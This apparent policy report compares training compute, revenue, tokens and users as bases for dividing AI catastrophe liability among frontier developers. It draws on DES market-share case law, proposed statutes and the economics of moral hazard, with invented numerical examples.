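# Choosing training compute, revenue or usage as the base for apportioning AI catastrophe liability

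## What an apportionment base is and where it would be used

An apportionment base is the quantity a court or statute uses to divide a loss among several firms. Each firm's share is its amount of that quantity divided by the total for all firms in the scheme. American courts have divided damages among drug makers by their sales, and a US agency charges banks for deposit insurance by formula. Apportionment has come up for AI because a handful of companies build the most capable ("frontier") models, and a catastrophe involving one of those models might cost more than its developer owns, or leave no proof of whose model it was. Lawmakers could divide such a loss by each company's training compute, its revenue, or how much its models are used.

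Take a loss of $100 billion. Attackers have used an AI model to help them write software that shut down power grids and hospital networks. Three developers, A, B and C, each had a model that could have given this help, and nobody can prove which of the three the attackers used. Say that A did half of the three firms' training computation but earned only a fifth of their revenue and had a tenth of their users. (These figures are invented, and so are those for B and C.) If a court makes each firm pay its share, the bills come out like this:

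| Base | A pays | B pays | C pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | $50 billion | $30 billion | $20 billion |
| Revenue | $20 billion | $30 billion | $50 billion |
| Active users | $10 billion | $30 billion | $60 billion |

Nothing about the attack differs from row to row, yet A's bill varies fivefold.

### Two situations that call for a base

In the example, nobody can identify the source of the harm. That is likeliest with open-weight models, whose trained parameters the developer publishes so that anyone can run and alter them. As Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, points out, the victims of a cyberattack will often struggle to show that the attacker used one particular open-weight model. They would have an easier time if the developer had kept the model on its own servers and sold access to it, because the servers can log what customers do.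 So the duty to prove causation gives a developer a reason to pick the riskier form of release. A measured base would take some of that reward away, since the developer would owe a share whether or not anyone traced the attack to its model. (How large a share is another matter. A free download may bring in no revenue at all.)

The other situation is that everyone knows whose model caused the harm, but the firm cannot pay. Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, doubts that any single AI firm could cover losses on the scale of Hurricane Katrina, which caused an estimated $125 billion in damage, or the coronavirus pandemic, which cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion. Lawyers call a defendant who cannot pay the full damages "judgment-proof". This is a problem even before a disaster, because a firm that can lose no more than it owns has little reason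 to guard against larger losses.

Ramakrishnan gives the example of a developer with $5 billion in assets that faces a possible catastrophe costing $200 billion. A basic safety regime costs $10 million and leaves a 1% risk, while an advanced one costs $50 million and leaves a 0.5% risk. Spending the extra $40 million would save society an expected $1 billion. But even if the developer must pay for any harm it causes, careful or not, it can lose only its $5 billion. Its own expected saving is therefore 0.5% of $5 billion, or $25 million, so it will choose the basic regime.

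Insurance could in principle fill part of the gap. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a proposal for building an AI insurance market, recommends involving traditional insurers and reinsurers in covering frontier catastrophes but describes them as unlikely to supply most of the money.

A base serves a different purpose in each of these two situations. When the source is unknown, a firm's share substitutes for missing evidence by estimating the chance that its model did the damage, or the risk the firm created. When the source is known but insolvent, the firms that pay are those whose models did not do the damage, so their shares can't be defended as estimates of causation. The shares need another justification, such as the incentive they give firms to monitor one another.

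If A caused the $100 billion loss and can pay $40 billion, B and C split the remaining $60 billion. If the base is training compute, B pays $36 billion and C pays $24 billion. If the base is revenue, B pays $22.5 billion and C pays $37.5 billion.

### The forms of liability

Where a base enters a case, and who loses if a firm goes bankrupt, depends on the liability rule.

**Joint and several liability** lets an injured person collect all the damages from any one defendant at fault. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a $100,000 injury for which the victim is 1% at fault, a rich defendant 1% and a much poorer defendant 98%. After subtracting the victim's own 1% share, the victim can collect the remaining $99,000 from the rich defendant alone. The rich defendant can then sue the poorer one for its share (a claim for "contribution"),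 but bears the loss if the poorer one has no money.

Under **several liability**, each defendant pays only its own share, even if others cannot pay theirs. In the same example, the rich defendant owes $1,000, and if the poorer one is bankrupt, the victim does not receive the other $98,000.

**Market-share liability** divides damages among makers according to their shares of sales when nobody can identify which of them made the harmful item. American courts developed it in suits over the drug DES. Ramakrishnan treats those suits as the best-known example of courts relaxing the requirement to prove causation when the ordinary rule would shut out a whole class of plausible claims.

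**Risk-contribution liability** divides damages according to how much each defendant added to the risk. To judge this, a court can weigh market share alongside other evidence, such as the precautions each defendant took. Of the rules here, this one leaves the most room for evidence that one AI developer's models were more dangerous than another's.

**Residual liability** is the part of a loss that the responsible firm cannot pay and that other firms must cover. Ordinary tort law (the law of compensation for wrongful injury) does not make a firm cover another's losses merely because they are in the same industry, so a legislature would have to create this obligation.

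Under several liability, the base determines how much the victim can collect from each firm. Under joint and several liability, it matters later, when the defendants dispute contribution among themselves, and the victim can collect without waiting for the outcome.

### Five candidate bases

- **Model compute**: all the floating-point operations (FLOP, the single arithmetic steps in which engineers count computation) that go towards making one model.
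- **Cumulative compute**: the FLOP that a firm spends on training and research over all its models in a stated period. The EU's AI Act uses "cumulative" differently, for the total behind a single model.
- **Revenue**: the money a firm takes in during a stated period, either in total or from AI products alone.
- **Tokens served**: the units of text or other data that a firm's models read and produce in use.
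- **Active users**: the people who use a service at least once in a stated period.

The two compute measures depend on the development of models, while the other three depend mostly on their sale and use. A laboratory that trains a very capable model and keeps it in-house could therefore have a very large share under a compute measure and almost none under one based on sales.

### Friedman's shared residual liability

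Friedman, then a law student at the University of Pennsylvania, made the most direct proposal for using such a base. He models it on state insurance guaranty associations, through which the other insurers in a state cover the claims of a failed insurer's policyholders. Under his proposal, if a frontier AI firm causes a catastrophe whose damages exceed what it can pay, all the other frontier firms would have to cover the excess together.

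Friedman's default trigger is exhaustion, meaning that the other firms owe nothing until the responsible firm has run out of money. This limits moral hazard, the tendency to take more risk when somebody else will bear part of the cost. But he isn't sure exhaustion is right for AI, because the failing firm might be close to an important safety discovery, or a less scrupulous competitor might buy its assets and hire its staff. So he lists alternatives: a fixed sum, a percentage of the firm's maximum capacity to pay, a decision by an administrative authority, or exhaustion with exceptions. If the other firms pay before the responsible firm runs out of money, their payments could count as a loan that the responsible firm must repay over time.

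Each firm's share of the excess would depend on its riskiness. A safer firm would owe less when a rival caused a disaster, so every firm would have a reason to become safer, even though its rivals would cover the excess if it caused one itself. Sharing the excess would also give firms a reason to police one another. In Ramakrishnan's example, moving from the basic to the advanced safety regime was worth only $25 million to the developer. If its rivals had to cover the other $195 billion, the same move would save them an expected $975 million, so they could profitably pay the $40 million cost themselves. Friedman expects firms to negotiate safety agreements, share alignment tools (methods for detecting and constraining dangerous behaviour in AI systems) and set up mutual insurance, and he suggests an antitrust exemption to protect such cooperation.

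Friedman suggests approximating a firm's riskiness with a formula whose inputs include compute, parameter count (the number of adjustable values inside a model) and revenue from AI products. He compares this to how the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, the US agency that insures bank deposits, combines financial and risk measures to set what banks pay. *Turning Rivals into Watchdogs*, his shorter account for the Oxford law faculty's blog, includes only compute and revenue. He refers readers to his longer academic paper on which firms to include and which events count. Neither shorter piece assigns weights to the inputs or specifies whether compute means one model's total or the whole firm's.

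These inputs fit Friedman's purpose less well than he suggests. Compute, parameter count and revenue all measure size, so under a formula using only those three, a firm could cut its share by training smaller models or selling less, but not by adding safeguards. Friedman offers the inputs as examples, and his comparison with banks implies that a fuller formula could include evidence of precautions. That evidence would then have to provide the incentive he cares about most. Elsewhere in the article, he warns that a safety rule tied to a fixed parameter threshold could soon miss dangerous models, as new designs reach the same abilities at smaller sizes. For the same reason, a formula that counts parameters would undercharge the developers of those models.

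The scheme also depends on courts first holding the responsible firm liable, and Friedman accepts that it would have little effect if they rarely did. Ramakrishnan prefers negligence, under which a firm pays only if it failed to take reasonable care. He argues that even a firm that could not pay the full damages would then have a reason to spend on safety, because good precautions might persuade a jury to clear it. This addresses part of the incentive problem without sharing liability among firms, but the victims of a firm that a jury cleared would get no damages from it and would have no residual claim on the rest of the industry.

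### The ARCH bill's causal factors

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from advanced technology, proposes a different approach in its *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*, or ARCH Act, a July 2026 draft of a model bill that state legislatures can adopt or amend. The act would make frontier developers strictly liable for catastrophic harm, which means that victims would not have to prove carelessness. Such harm includes killing 100 or more people, seriously injuring 500 or more, or doing over $1 billion of property damage within twelve months. In a summary of its reasons, the Future of Life Institute (2026) argues that victims cannot prove negligence or defect when the evidence is inside a few companies' laboratories.

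Liability under the bill is joint and several among the developers in a model's "chain of development", which takes in those who built the models it derives from. A developer that pays may seek contribution from the others in proportion to their causal contribution, and the bill names three factors for working this out:

1. how far each developer's contribution to the model's capabilities was a proximate cause of the harm (a cause close enough for the law to count);
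2. how far each developer contributed to the configuration in which the model was running when the harm occurred;
3. how close each developer's actions were to the harm, in time and in function.

None of these is a number. The bill contains a compute figure, 10²⁶ FLOP, in brackets for the legislature to settle, but it only helps decide who counts as a frontier developer. The Future of Life Institute's companion draft on defective products, the *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* (2026), likewise authorises joint and several liability across the AI value chain.

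Causal factors are appealing when one firm trained a model and another altered it, because the court can look at what each did. They help much less in the $100 billion case. The bill applies to developers in the chain of the model that caused the harm, so a plaintiff who can't identify that model can't show which developers are liable. The bill also doesn't cover the shortfall when an insolvent firm has nobody else in its chain. If A built the model alone and can pay only $40 billion, B and C owe nothing under the bill and the victims bear the other $60 billion.

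Factors also leave much to the judgment of whoever applies them. Nguyen and colleagues asked 199 mock jurors to divide fault in everyday AI accidents, and 36% assigned some of it to the AI system itself. When told that a machine cannot bear legal fault, these jurors often shifted that blame to the victim or the user. The accidents were small and involved no dispute between developers, so the study is only weak evidence of how a court would divide liability for a catastrophe between two of them. Still, a measured base would leave less room for shifting blame in this way.

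### The law in December 2026

No enacted American law described in the recent scholarship divides an AI catastrophe loss by compute, revenue or usage. Ramakrishnan finds that the common law of torts, which judges develop case by case, largely governs frontier AI for now. Statutes in California and New York require developers to adopt safety protocols against catastrophic behaviour by their models, but do not set rules for sharing the cost of harm. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) report in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* that California's S.B. 53 does not focus on liability for harm and limits financial penalties to $1 million. The closest thing to an apportionment rule is a 2026 Colorado law. Nguyen and colleagues report that it allocates relative fault between developers and deployers (the firms that put a model to use) in certain discrimination cases. This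 allocation depends on a judgment about conduct rather than a measured quantity, and the rule does not concern catastrophes.

In *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows*, Hilbert (2026) finds no unifying federal legislation on AI companies' responsibility. Among the remaining gaps, he lists who owes what share when many parties build one system. He is describing law in force, so his finding doesn't rule out an apportionment formula in a bill before Congress. His own method is closer to the ARCH bill's than to Friedman's, because he would grade each actor's responsibility by how specific its intentions were and how foreseeable the harm was.

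Judges could adopt a measured base without a statute, as they did for DES. They have had little occasion to do so in the early chatbot suits. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* and *Raine v. OpenAI*, two of the suits Ramakrishnan discusses, each family knows which chatbot the teenager who died was using.

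## Set the tests that a base must pass

Whether a legislature or a judge adopts it, an apportionment base affects firms long before any catastrophe, because each firm can work out roughly what it would owe. The calculation has two steps:

*Share = the firm's amount of the base ÷ the total for all firms in the scheme*

*Expected charge = probability of the loss × size of the loss × share*

Suppose the chance of a $100 billion loss is 1% a year, so the industry expects to pay $1 billion a year. A unit might be some number of FLOP, a billion dollars of revenue or ten million users, and the arithmetic is the same for each. A firm with 40 of the scheme's 100 units has a 40% share and an expected charge of $400 million a year. If it adds 10 units and its rivals add none, it has 50 of 110 units, or 45.5%, and its expected charge rises to about $455 million.

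### Any base is a charge on what it counts

The 10 extra units cost the firm about $55 million a year, on top of what it spent on chips or marketing to get them. The base is in effect a tax on whatever it counts, so counting FLOP makes training more expensive and counting tokens makes answering customers' questions more expensive.

Firms can respond to liability by doing less of the activity that creates it or by charging customers more for it. Shavell (1980), in *Strict Liability versus Negligence*, describes taxi drivers who must pay for every pedestrian they injure. They raise their fares by the expected cost of the accidents, so people take fewer taxis. According to *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026), a liable model provider that sells access by the token might easily pass its liability on to its business customers in the same way, through higher fees.

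Whether this is a good thing depends on how the danger changes as the firm grows. In the calculation above, the chance of a loss stayed at 1%, so the firm's extra $55 million only reduced its rivals' combined expected charge, from $600 million to about $545 million. If a 10% rise in the industry's units instead makes a catastrophe 10% more likely, the industry's expected loss rises to $1.1 billion and the firm's charge to $500 million. The firm then pays an extra $100 million, which equals the expected harm that its growth adds. A proportional share therefore puts the right price on growth if danger rises in proportion to the base, but it discourages harmless growth if danger doesn't rise at all.

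Danger might also rise faster than the base. Charreire and Langlais (2020), in *Should environment be a concern for competition policy*, model polluting firms whose expected harm grows with the square of their combined output. If the firms divide the damages by market share, a firm with 40% of the output pays for only 70% of the harm that its last unit adds. Guttel and Leshem (2014), in *The Uneasy Case of Multiple Injurers' Liability*, credit Lewis Kornhauser and Richard Revesz with showing in 1989 that proportional division leads firms to do too much of an activity when harm rises faster than the activity itself.

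### Why counting size alone weakens care

The same firm, with 40 units out of 100, could spend $50 million on a precaution that lowers the chance of a $100 billion loss that year from 1% to 0.9%. Society would save an expected $100 million (0.1% of $100 billion), twice what the precaution costs. But the firm bears only 40% of any loss. Its rivals would get $60 million of the savings and it would get only $40 million, so it declines. No firm with a share below half would buy this precaution for its own savings alone, and in an industry of three or four similar developers, that could be all of them.

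The rivals could contribute to the cost, as Friedman hopes, but they would have to agree on who pays, and each would prefer the others to pay.

This example assumes the firms share the whole loss, as they might if nobody could identify its source. Under Friedman's exhaustion rule, a firm that owned $40 billion and might cause the loss itself would also save only $40 million.

Economists distinguish between a firm's activity level and its care level. In driving, the activity level is the number of miles driven, and the care level is how cautiously one drives each mile (Trout 2025, *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*). Shavell's article explains why the distinction matters to liability. Under negligence, drivers who take proper care never pay for accidents, so they have no reason to drive less. Under strict liability, they pay for every accident, so they have a reason both to drive carefully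 and to drive less. Courts could in theory add mileage to the negligence standard, but they would then have to decide how far each person ought to drive.

Shavell argues that injurers will tend to choose badly on anything the negligence standard omits, which can include a firm's research into safety technology as well as mileage. A base that counts only compute or sales has the opposite gap. It gives firms a reason to limit their activity, but a firm that takes more care keeps only a fraction of what that care saves.

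Strict liability works in Shavell's simplest cases because one injurer pays for all the harm. Dividing that payment among several injurers creates the problem that Holmstrom (1982), in *Moral Hazard in Teams*, studied in groups of workers who share their joint output. A worker who puts in more effort does all the extra work but receives only part of the extra output, so each is tempted to free-ride on the rest. Border's lecture notes, *Moral hazard in teams*, set out the underlying constraint that a sharing rule must hand out exactly what the team produces, whatever that amount is. A rule that divides a catastrophe loss has the same constraint if the firms' payments must add up to the loss.

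Holmstrom's remedy is to drop that constraint and let an outsider run a scheme in which the payments don't have to sum to the harm. For AI developers, this could mean charging every firm the full $100 billion and giving the state whatever the victims don't need. The firm in the example would then save $100 million by taking its precaution, so it would take it. But Rasmusen (1987), in *Moral Hazard in Risk-Averse Teams*, points out that the remedy is not generally reliable when people dislike risk. A simpler obstacle in a catastrophe is that firms unable to pay one share of $100 billion can't pay all of it.

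Charreire and Langlais examine a related remedy, a multiplier on damages. In their model, each of *n* identical firms receives only 1/*n* of the benefit of its own care, whether the court splits the damages equally or by market share. Multiplying the damages by *n* would correct this for any given level of output. The firms still take less care and produce less than would be best, partly because each has enough market power to restrict its sales.

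### How much a careful firm should save

A cheaper way to encourage care is to give a careful firm a smaller share, for instance through a risk weight (a multiplier that reflects evidence of danger or precautions). Even a small reduction can be enough. After the precaution, the industry's expected loss is $900 million. If the firm's share also falls from 40% to 38.8%, the firm saves just over $50 million, which covers the cost of the precaution.

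At a share of 33.3%, the firm expects to pay $300 million. It saves the full $100 million that society saves, and its rivals still expect to pay $600 million. This discount is right because it neither benefits the rivals nor shifts costs onto them. At a share of 20%, the firm would expect to pay only $180 million. It would willingly spend up to $220 million on a precaution worth $100 million, since more than half of its gain would come at its rivals' expense.

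Guttel and Leshem show that dividing damages according to carelessness does not automatically lead firms to take the right amount of care. In their example, two manufacturers make components for one product, which injures consumers only if both components are defective. Each component has a two-thirds chance of being defective if its maker is careless and a one-third chance if its maker is careful. An injury costs $90, and being careful costs $16. It would be best for exactly one manufacturer to take care, since this lowers the expected harm from $40 to $20. If a court divides damages in proportion to the defect rates and neither firm takes care, each expects to pay $20. A firm that alone takes care expects to pay a third of the $20 in damages plus $16 for care, or about $22.67, so neither firm takes care.

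The result reverses when each firm's care is worth more if the other is careful too. The firms then compete for the smaller share and may spend too much on care. AI misuse could resemble this case. Attackers who can choose among three models will probably pick the one with the weakest safeguards, so one firm's safeguards may achieve little until the others have them. Some overspending would worry a lawmaker less here than in most industries, because developers that can't pay for a catastrophe otherwise have too little reason to prevent one.

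### Five tests

The following tests are an inference from this economics and from the practical needs of a scheme, rather than an established legal standard.

1. The base should follow danger. Firms with more of it should be more likely to cause a catastrophe, or likely to cause a worse one, and by a roughly proportional amount. Jacobsen, Knittel and colleagues (2020), in *The Use of Regression Statistics to Analyze Imperfect Pricing Policies*, offer a way to measure the fit. Under certain conditions, the relative benefit of an imperfect tax equals the R² from a regression of the true harm on the taxed quantity, meaning the fraction of the variation in harm that the quantity explains. Nobody can run that regression for AI catastrophes, so the evidence for AI must be indirect.

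2. The base should respond to precaution. A firm that makes its models safer should owe less, even if it stays the same size. A base can also fall for the wrong reason. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that a developer that delays a release for more testing risks losing market share to less cautious competitors. Under a revenue base, the delay would lower the developer's share of liability too, but so would a delay caused by a shortage of chips.

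3. Someone outside the firm should be able to measure and audit it. Shavell notes that a court might struggle to find out how many miles a person drives. Companies keep better records than drivers do, but a scheme still needs one definition of what to count and access to the records that prove it.

4. The base should be costly to shift or disguise. If a firm can halve its share by moving a contract to another company or relabelling a training run, its expected charge falls and the danger doesn't.

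5. Firms should know the base before the loss. They can't respond to a charge that a court invents afterwards, and an insurer can't set a premium for a share that it can't estimate.

A base that responds to precaution is often hard to audit. Trout observes that insurers tend to find care harder to assess than activity, and an auditor of AI developers would probably have the same trouble. Counting the chips in a data centre is easier than judging whether a model's safeguards would stop a determined attacker. A scheme may therefore need to start from a base that auditors can verify, then adjust for precautions using less certain evidence.

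### Ability to pay is a separate aim

None of these tests requires that a firm can afford its share. Suppose a laboratory accounts for 60% of the danger but has only $5 billion. If a $100 billion loss occurs and liability is several, the laboratory owes $60 billion, but the victims receive at most $5 billion from it. A base that followed assets would raise more money by shifting liability to a large, diversified technology company. But if that company creates little danger, it has little to correct, and the laboratory owes less for the same conduct.

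The conflict is less severe if firms pay before the loss. The laboratory's share of the expected loss is $600 million a year, which it might be able to pay even though $60 billion would bankrupt it. A legislature could also divide the loss according to danger first, then divide whatever remains unpaid according to ability to pay. Mixing the two aims in one base would make it hard to tell whether a firm has a large share because it is dangerous or because it is rich.

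### Thresholds invite firms to stop just below them

Most schemes will exempt small developers, as the Future of Life Institute's ARCH bill does with its 10²⁶ FLOP threshold. Suppose a scheme exempts every firm with 10 units or fewer, and the firms already in it have 100 units between them. A firm with 10 units owes nothing. With 11 units, it has 11 out of 111, and its expected charge is about $99 million a year. A twelfth unit would add only about $8 million. The firm therefore has a strong reason to stay at 10 units.

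Evidence from small businesses in the United Kingdom suggests that such incentives change behaviour. A business whose sales pass a certain threshold must register for value-added tax (VAT) and charge it to customers. *VAT Notches, Voluntary Registration, and Bunching* (Liu, Lockwood and colleagues, 2021) examined more than 3.4 million annual turnover figures from almost a million companies between 2004 and 2015. It found more companies just below the threshold than would be expected if the threshold had no effect. This "bunching" was stronger among businesses that sold mainly to the public, who cannot reclaim the tax. Still, 43% of companies below the threshold had registered anyway, often because registration let them reclaim tax on their purchases.

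The companies could have been staying small or just reporting smaller sales. The 2021 study found some signs of under-reporting. In a follow-up, Liu, Lockwood and Tam (2024) found that annual turnover growth slowed by about one percentage point as companies approached the threshold, with no sign of faster growth after they passed it. The companies' costs followed a similar pattern, which suggests that most of the slowdown was real. A company that only hid sales would have no reason to buy fewer supplies.

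These companies were small (the threshold was £85,000 when the 2021 study came out), so we can infer little about AI developers from the size of the effect, but its direction probably carries over. A developer near a compute threshold could also focus on getting more capability from each FLOP, and so build a dangerous model without crossing the threshold.

One remedy is to subtract the first 10 units from every firm's total. The eleventh unit would then cost about as much as the twelfth, so firms would have no sudden jump to avoid. But each separate company would receive the allowance, so a developer would gain by splitting into several companies.

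### When to measure the base

If a scheme set each firm's share every January from the previous year's figures, firms and insurers would know the shares before a loss. But a firm that expanded in February would pay nothing extra for the added danger until the next January, and a firm could postpone a large training run until after the measuring date. Averaging over several years would make such timing less profitable, but it would also delay the reward for scaling back a dangerous activity.

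If the scheme instead measures the base on the day of the loss, expansion raises a firm's expected charge immediately. But the firm is less certain of its share, which also depends on what its rivals have done since the last published figures. Under the VAT rules, a business must register either if its taxable sales exceeded the threshold over the past twelve months or if it expects them to exceed it within the next thirty days.

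Measuring the base after the loss creates a much worse incentive. Suppose the scheme divides a $100 billion loss by revenue in the following year. The firm with 40 of 100 units would owe $40 billion. If it cut its revenue to 30 units, its share would fall to a third and it would save about $6.7 billion. Before the loss, when the chance of paying was 1%, the same cut would have saved it about $67 million in expectation. Firms would therefore have a hundred times as much reason to shrink after the loss, when shrinking could no longer prevent the harm. A company that entered the market after the catastrophe would also have to help pay for it.

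The measuring period also has to match the delay between a firm's conduct and the harm. The ARCH bill makes a developer that publishes a model's weights liable for foreseeable catastrophic harm that occurs within five years of the release. If an apportionment scheme counted only the year before the loss, a developer that had trained and published a dangerous model four years earlier and done little since could owe almost nothing.

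## Learn from the bases used for drugs, fuel, banks and reactors

American courts began dividing damages by sales in cases where the harm appeared much more than five years after the conduct. From 1947 to 1971, drug companies sold diethylstilbestrol (DES), a synthetic oestrogen, to prevent miscarriages. It could cause cancer and precancerous growths in daughters exposed before birth, and the cancer took at least 10 or 12 years to appear. By the time a daughter sued, her mother generally didn't know which company had made the pills she took.

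### Why California counted sales

Judith Sindell sued eleven drug companies without being able to show which of them, if any, had made the DES her mother took. About 200 companies had produced it. The Supreme Court of California allowed her claim in *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), adapting a rule from an earlier case about two hunters. Both had fired carelessly towards a third man, and nobody could tell whose shot hit him in the eye. The court had held each hunter liable for the whole injury unless he could prove that he hadn't caused it. That rule was easier to defend with two hunters than with 200 drug companies. Only five companies were left in Sindell's appeal, and quite possibly none of them had made the pills.

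The court got around this by counting sales instead of companies. Sindell's lawyers claimed that Eli Lilly and five or six other firms had made 90% of the DES on the market. If so, there was only a 10% chance that another firm had made the DES in her case. The court therefore let plaintiffs shift the burden of proof to the defendants if they sued the makers of a "substantial share" of the DES on the market. Any maker that could not clear itself would pay a share of the damages equal to its share of sales.

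The relevant sales were sales of DES prescribed to prevent miscarriage. Doctors also prescribed the drug for other conditions, and those pills could not have injured Sindell. A base for AI catastrophe liability should likewise leave out products that could not contribute to a catastrophe.

Justice Richardson, dissenting, objected that a company might have to pay even though it had probably played no part in the plaintiff's injury. The majority answered that each company would pay for roughly the harm its own pills had done. Suppose 1,000 women each suffer $1 million of harm. A company with 30% of sales pays $300,000 to each, or $300 million in total. Its pills probably injured about 300 of the women, so the total is about right, although much of the money goes to women injured by other companies' pills.

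This answer holds only when there are many injuries. If an AI model causes one $100 billion catastrophe, a developer with a 30% share pays $30 billion whether its model did all of the damage or none of it, and no later cases will correct the error. The 30% can then represent only a probability or a risk, not the cost of the harm the developer caused.

The court also considered a theory that applies more naturally to an industry with few firms. It came from a case about thirteen children injured by blasting caps in separate explosions. The defendants were six manufacturers that made up almost the entire American industry and had delegated some safety work to their trade association. A federal court in New York reasoned in 1972 that they had jointly controlled the risk by doing so. If the children could show that one of the six had made the caps, each manufacturer would have to prove that it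 wasn't responsible.

California's judges refused to apply this to DES because there were too many makers, the makers hadn't delegated safety work to a trade association, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had suggested or imposed many of their standards. Frontier AI has only a handful of developers, so it is closer to blasting caps. Friedman hopes that sharing liability would make developers cooperate on safety, but their cooperation could become evidence that they jointly control the risk. A statute meant to encourage cooperation should specify whether cooperating makes developers jointly liable.

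### Who pays for a missing company

Many DES makers had closed or were beyond the reach of California's courts, and the 1980 decision did not settle who would pay their shares. In *Brown v. Superior Court* (1988), the Supreme Court of California left the plaintiffs to bear those shares. Liability was several, meaning each defendant paid only for its own share of the market, so if the defendants had together sold 80% of the DES, a woman with $1 million in damages would receive $800,000.

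The plaintiffs had proposed a compromise: scaling up the defendants' shares until they totalled 100%. If the defendants together held 80% of the market, a company with 20% would have paid 25% of the damages. The court thought this fairer than joint liability, under which who paid would depend first on which company could afford to. It still rejected the compromise because companies would have had to pay for pills they hadn't sold.

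Washington's supreme court had already chosen a different rule, according to the survey of earlier cases in the New York Court of Appeals' *Hymowitz v. Eli Lilly & Co* (1989). The Washington rule presumed that all the defendants had equal shares adding up to 100%, then let each prove that its real share was smaller. The companies that couldn't prove their shares covered any gap. With four defendants, each would start at 25%. If two proved that their shares were only 10% and 5%, the other two would cover the remaining 85%, or 42.5% each.

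This could be harsh on a small company that had lost its records. DES makers had no reason in the 1950s to expect that they would need sales figures decades later. A statute could tell AI developers in advance that they will need records of their compute or revenue, and assign a high share to any developer that fails to keep them. Developers then couldn't reduce their share by keeping poor records.

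### From causing harm to creating risk

In *Collins v. Eli Lilly* (1984), Wisconsin's supreme court doubted that anyone could define the market for the drug DES and prove each company's share of it fairly. It instead created risk-contribution liability, which made each company liable in proportion to the risk of injury it had created for the plaintiff. A jury could consider a company's market share, but also whether it had tested DES, what part it had played in getting FDA approval and whether it had issued warnings.

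The extra factors meant that a careful company could owe less than a careless one of the same size. Market share alone did not reward care, which was one reason Missouri's supreme court rejected it in 1984. The court argued that the rule would do little to make products safer if every company faced liability regardless of its safety efforts. In 1989, New Jersey's supreme court refused to apply market-share liability to a childhood vaccine for a different reason. It feared that the threat of liability would reduce the supply of needed drugs.

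New York's judges, who had nearly 500 DES cases pending, agreed that Wisconsin's approach was the most refined. But they feared delays and inconsistent results if a jury had to weigh the conduct of scores of companies in every case. This objection is much weaker for an AI catastrophe, because there would be few developers to compare and a regulator could compare them once a year for the whole scheme.

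The New York Court of Appeals, the state's highest court, based each company's liability on its share of national sales. It admitted that these shares would not match the injuries each company had caused in New York, since a company might have sold far more in some states than in others. It justified them as a measure of the risk each company had created for the public at large.

Because companies were paying for the risk they had created, the court did not let them escape liability by proving that they hadn't made the pills in question. A company could avoid liability only by showing that it had not sold DES for use in pregnancy. Judge Mollen agreed with using the national market but thought that companies should be able to clear themselves by proving they hadn't made the pills. The majority replied that a large manufacturer could then avoid liability in many cases "just because it manufactured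 a memorably shaped pill". The US Supreme Court declined to hear appeals from three drug companies, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Court OKs Shared Liability of Drug Firms in DES Case*.

The shape of a pill was a matter of luck, but an AI developer can choose whether to keep logs that would show if an attacker used its model. Suppose a developer has $40 billion, its share of a $100 billion loss is 30%, and there is a 30% chance that it caused the loss. Suppose also that its rivals keep no logs.

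- If the developer also keeps no logs, nobody can identify the source and it pays $30 billion.
- If it keeps perfect logs and the law lets it clear itself, it has a 30% chance of losing its $40 billion and a 70% chance of paying nothing. On average it pays $12 billion.
- If it keeps perfect logs but the law doesn't let it clear itself, it has a 30% chance of losing $40 billion and a 70% chance of paying $30 billion. On average it pays $33 billion.

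New York's rule would therefore discourage logging, while California's would strongly encourage it. Part of that encouragement arises because an identified developer can't pay the whole $100 billion, so the scheme would still need residual liability for the rest. A scheme for AI should let developers clear themselves, at least with records they kept before the attack.

### How the parties reconstructed DES sales

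Once a court had chosen sales as the base, somebody had to find out how much each company had sold. The manufacturers had no records of who took their pills, because they supplied wholesalers, who supplied doctors and pharmacies. By the New York court's count, about 300 companies had sold DES for use in pregnancy, and they had continually entered and left the market over 24 years.

In California, the parties litigated over market shares for years. They first tried to work out sales for smaller areas, but eventually compiled national figures because a national market was the fairest one they could measure. New York adopted a national market partly because of that experience. It also had many plaintiffs whose mothers had taken DES in other states, and a local base could have required a separate set of shares for each of them.

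Even then, determining market shares was slow. In 1990, a New York court moved the question from every pending DES case to a single proceeding in Erie County. The plaintiffs wanted a jury to decide it, the trial judge refused, and an appeal followed. The New York Court of Appeals' *DES Market Share Litigation, Matter of* (1992) confirmed that they had a constitutional right to a jury, three years after the court had chosen the base. A legislature could avoid much of this delay by requiring AI developers to report their figures every year, before any loss occurs.

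Even with records, someone would have to decide how to count products that are resold. An earlier New York suit, *Bichler v. Eli Lilly*, mentions that Lilly dominated the DES market and also sold the drug in bulk to other drug companies. Counting the same DES as a sale by both Lilly and its customer would make the total too high, while counting it only for the final seller would leave some of the DES Lilly made out of Lilly's share. The same problem arises when an AI developer sells access to a model and another company resells it inside its own product.

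The size of a unit matters too, since two companies might sell the same number of DES pills in different strengths. Washington's supreme court dealt with this by asking for sales of pills of the relevant dosage and type. It also preferred local figures, but would accept county, state or national ones if local figures didn't exist. Counting AI models or customers could hide far larger differences than those between two doses of one drug.

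### Sales shares depend on equal danger

DES suited a sales base because every company used the same formula. One maker's pill was about as dangerous as another's of the same strength, so a company that sold twice as many created about twice the risk. In general, the chance that a firm's product did the harm is:

*(units sold × danger per unit) ÷ the sum of the same calculation for all firms*

If danger per unit is the same for every firm, it cancels out and the result is the firm's share of sales. Otherwise, the share of sales can be badly wrong.

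In the $100 billion example that opened the report, A, B and C had 20%, 30% and 50% of the revenue. Suppose a dollar of A's revenue carries ten times as much danger as a dollar of B's or C's, perhaps because A's model is much better at attacking computer networks. Weighted by danger, A's 20 then counts as 200, compared with 30 for B and 50 for C.

| Firm | Bill by revenue | Bill adjusted for danger |
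|---|---|---|
| A | $20 billion | $71 billion |
| B | $30 billion | $11 billion |
| C | $50 billion | $18 billion |

AI models fail the equal-danger condition because they differ in what they can do and in how well their safeguards work. One company may sell far more access to a small model that answers customers' questions but can't write working attack software than another company sells to a model that can. Two copies of the same model can also differ, since anyone who downloads an open-weight model may be able to remove its safeguards. Even a single copy can write a thousand tokens of a recipe and then a thousand tokens of malicious code.

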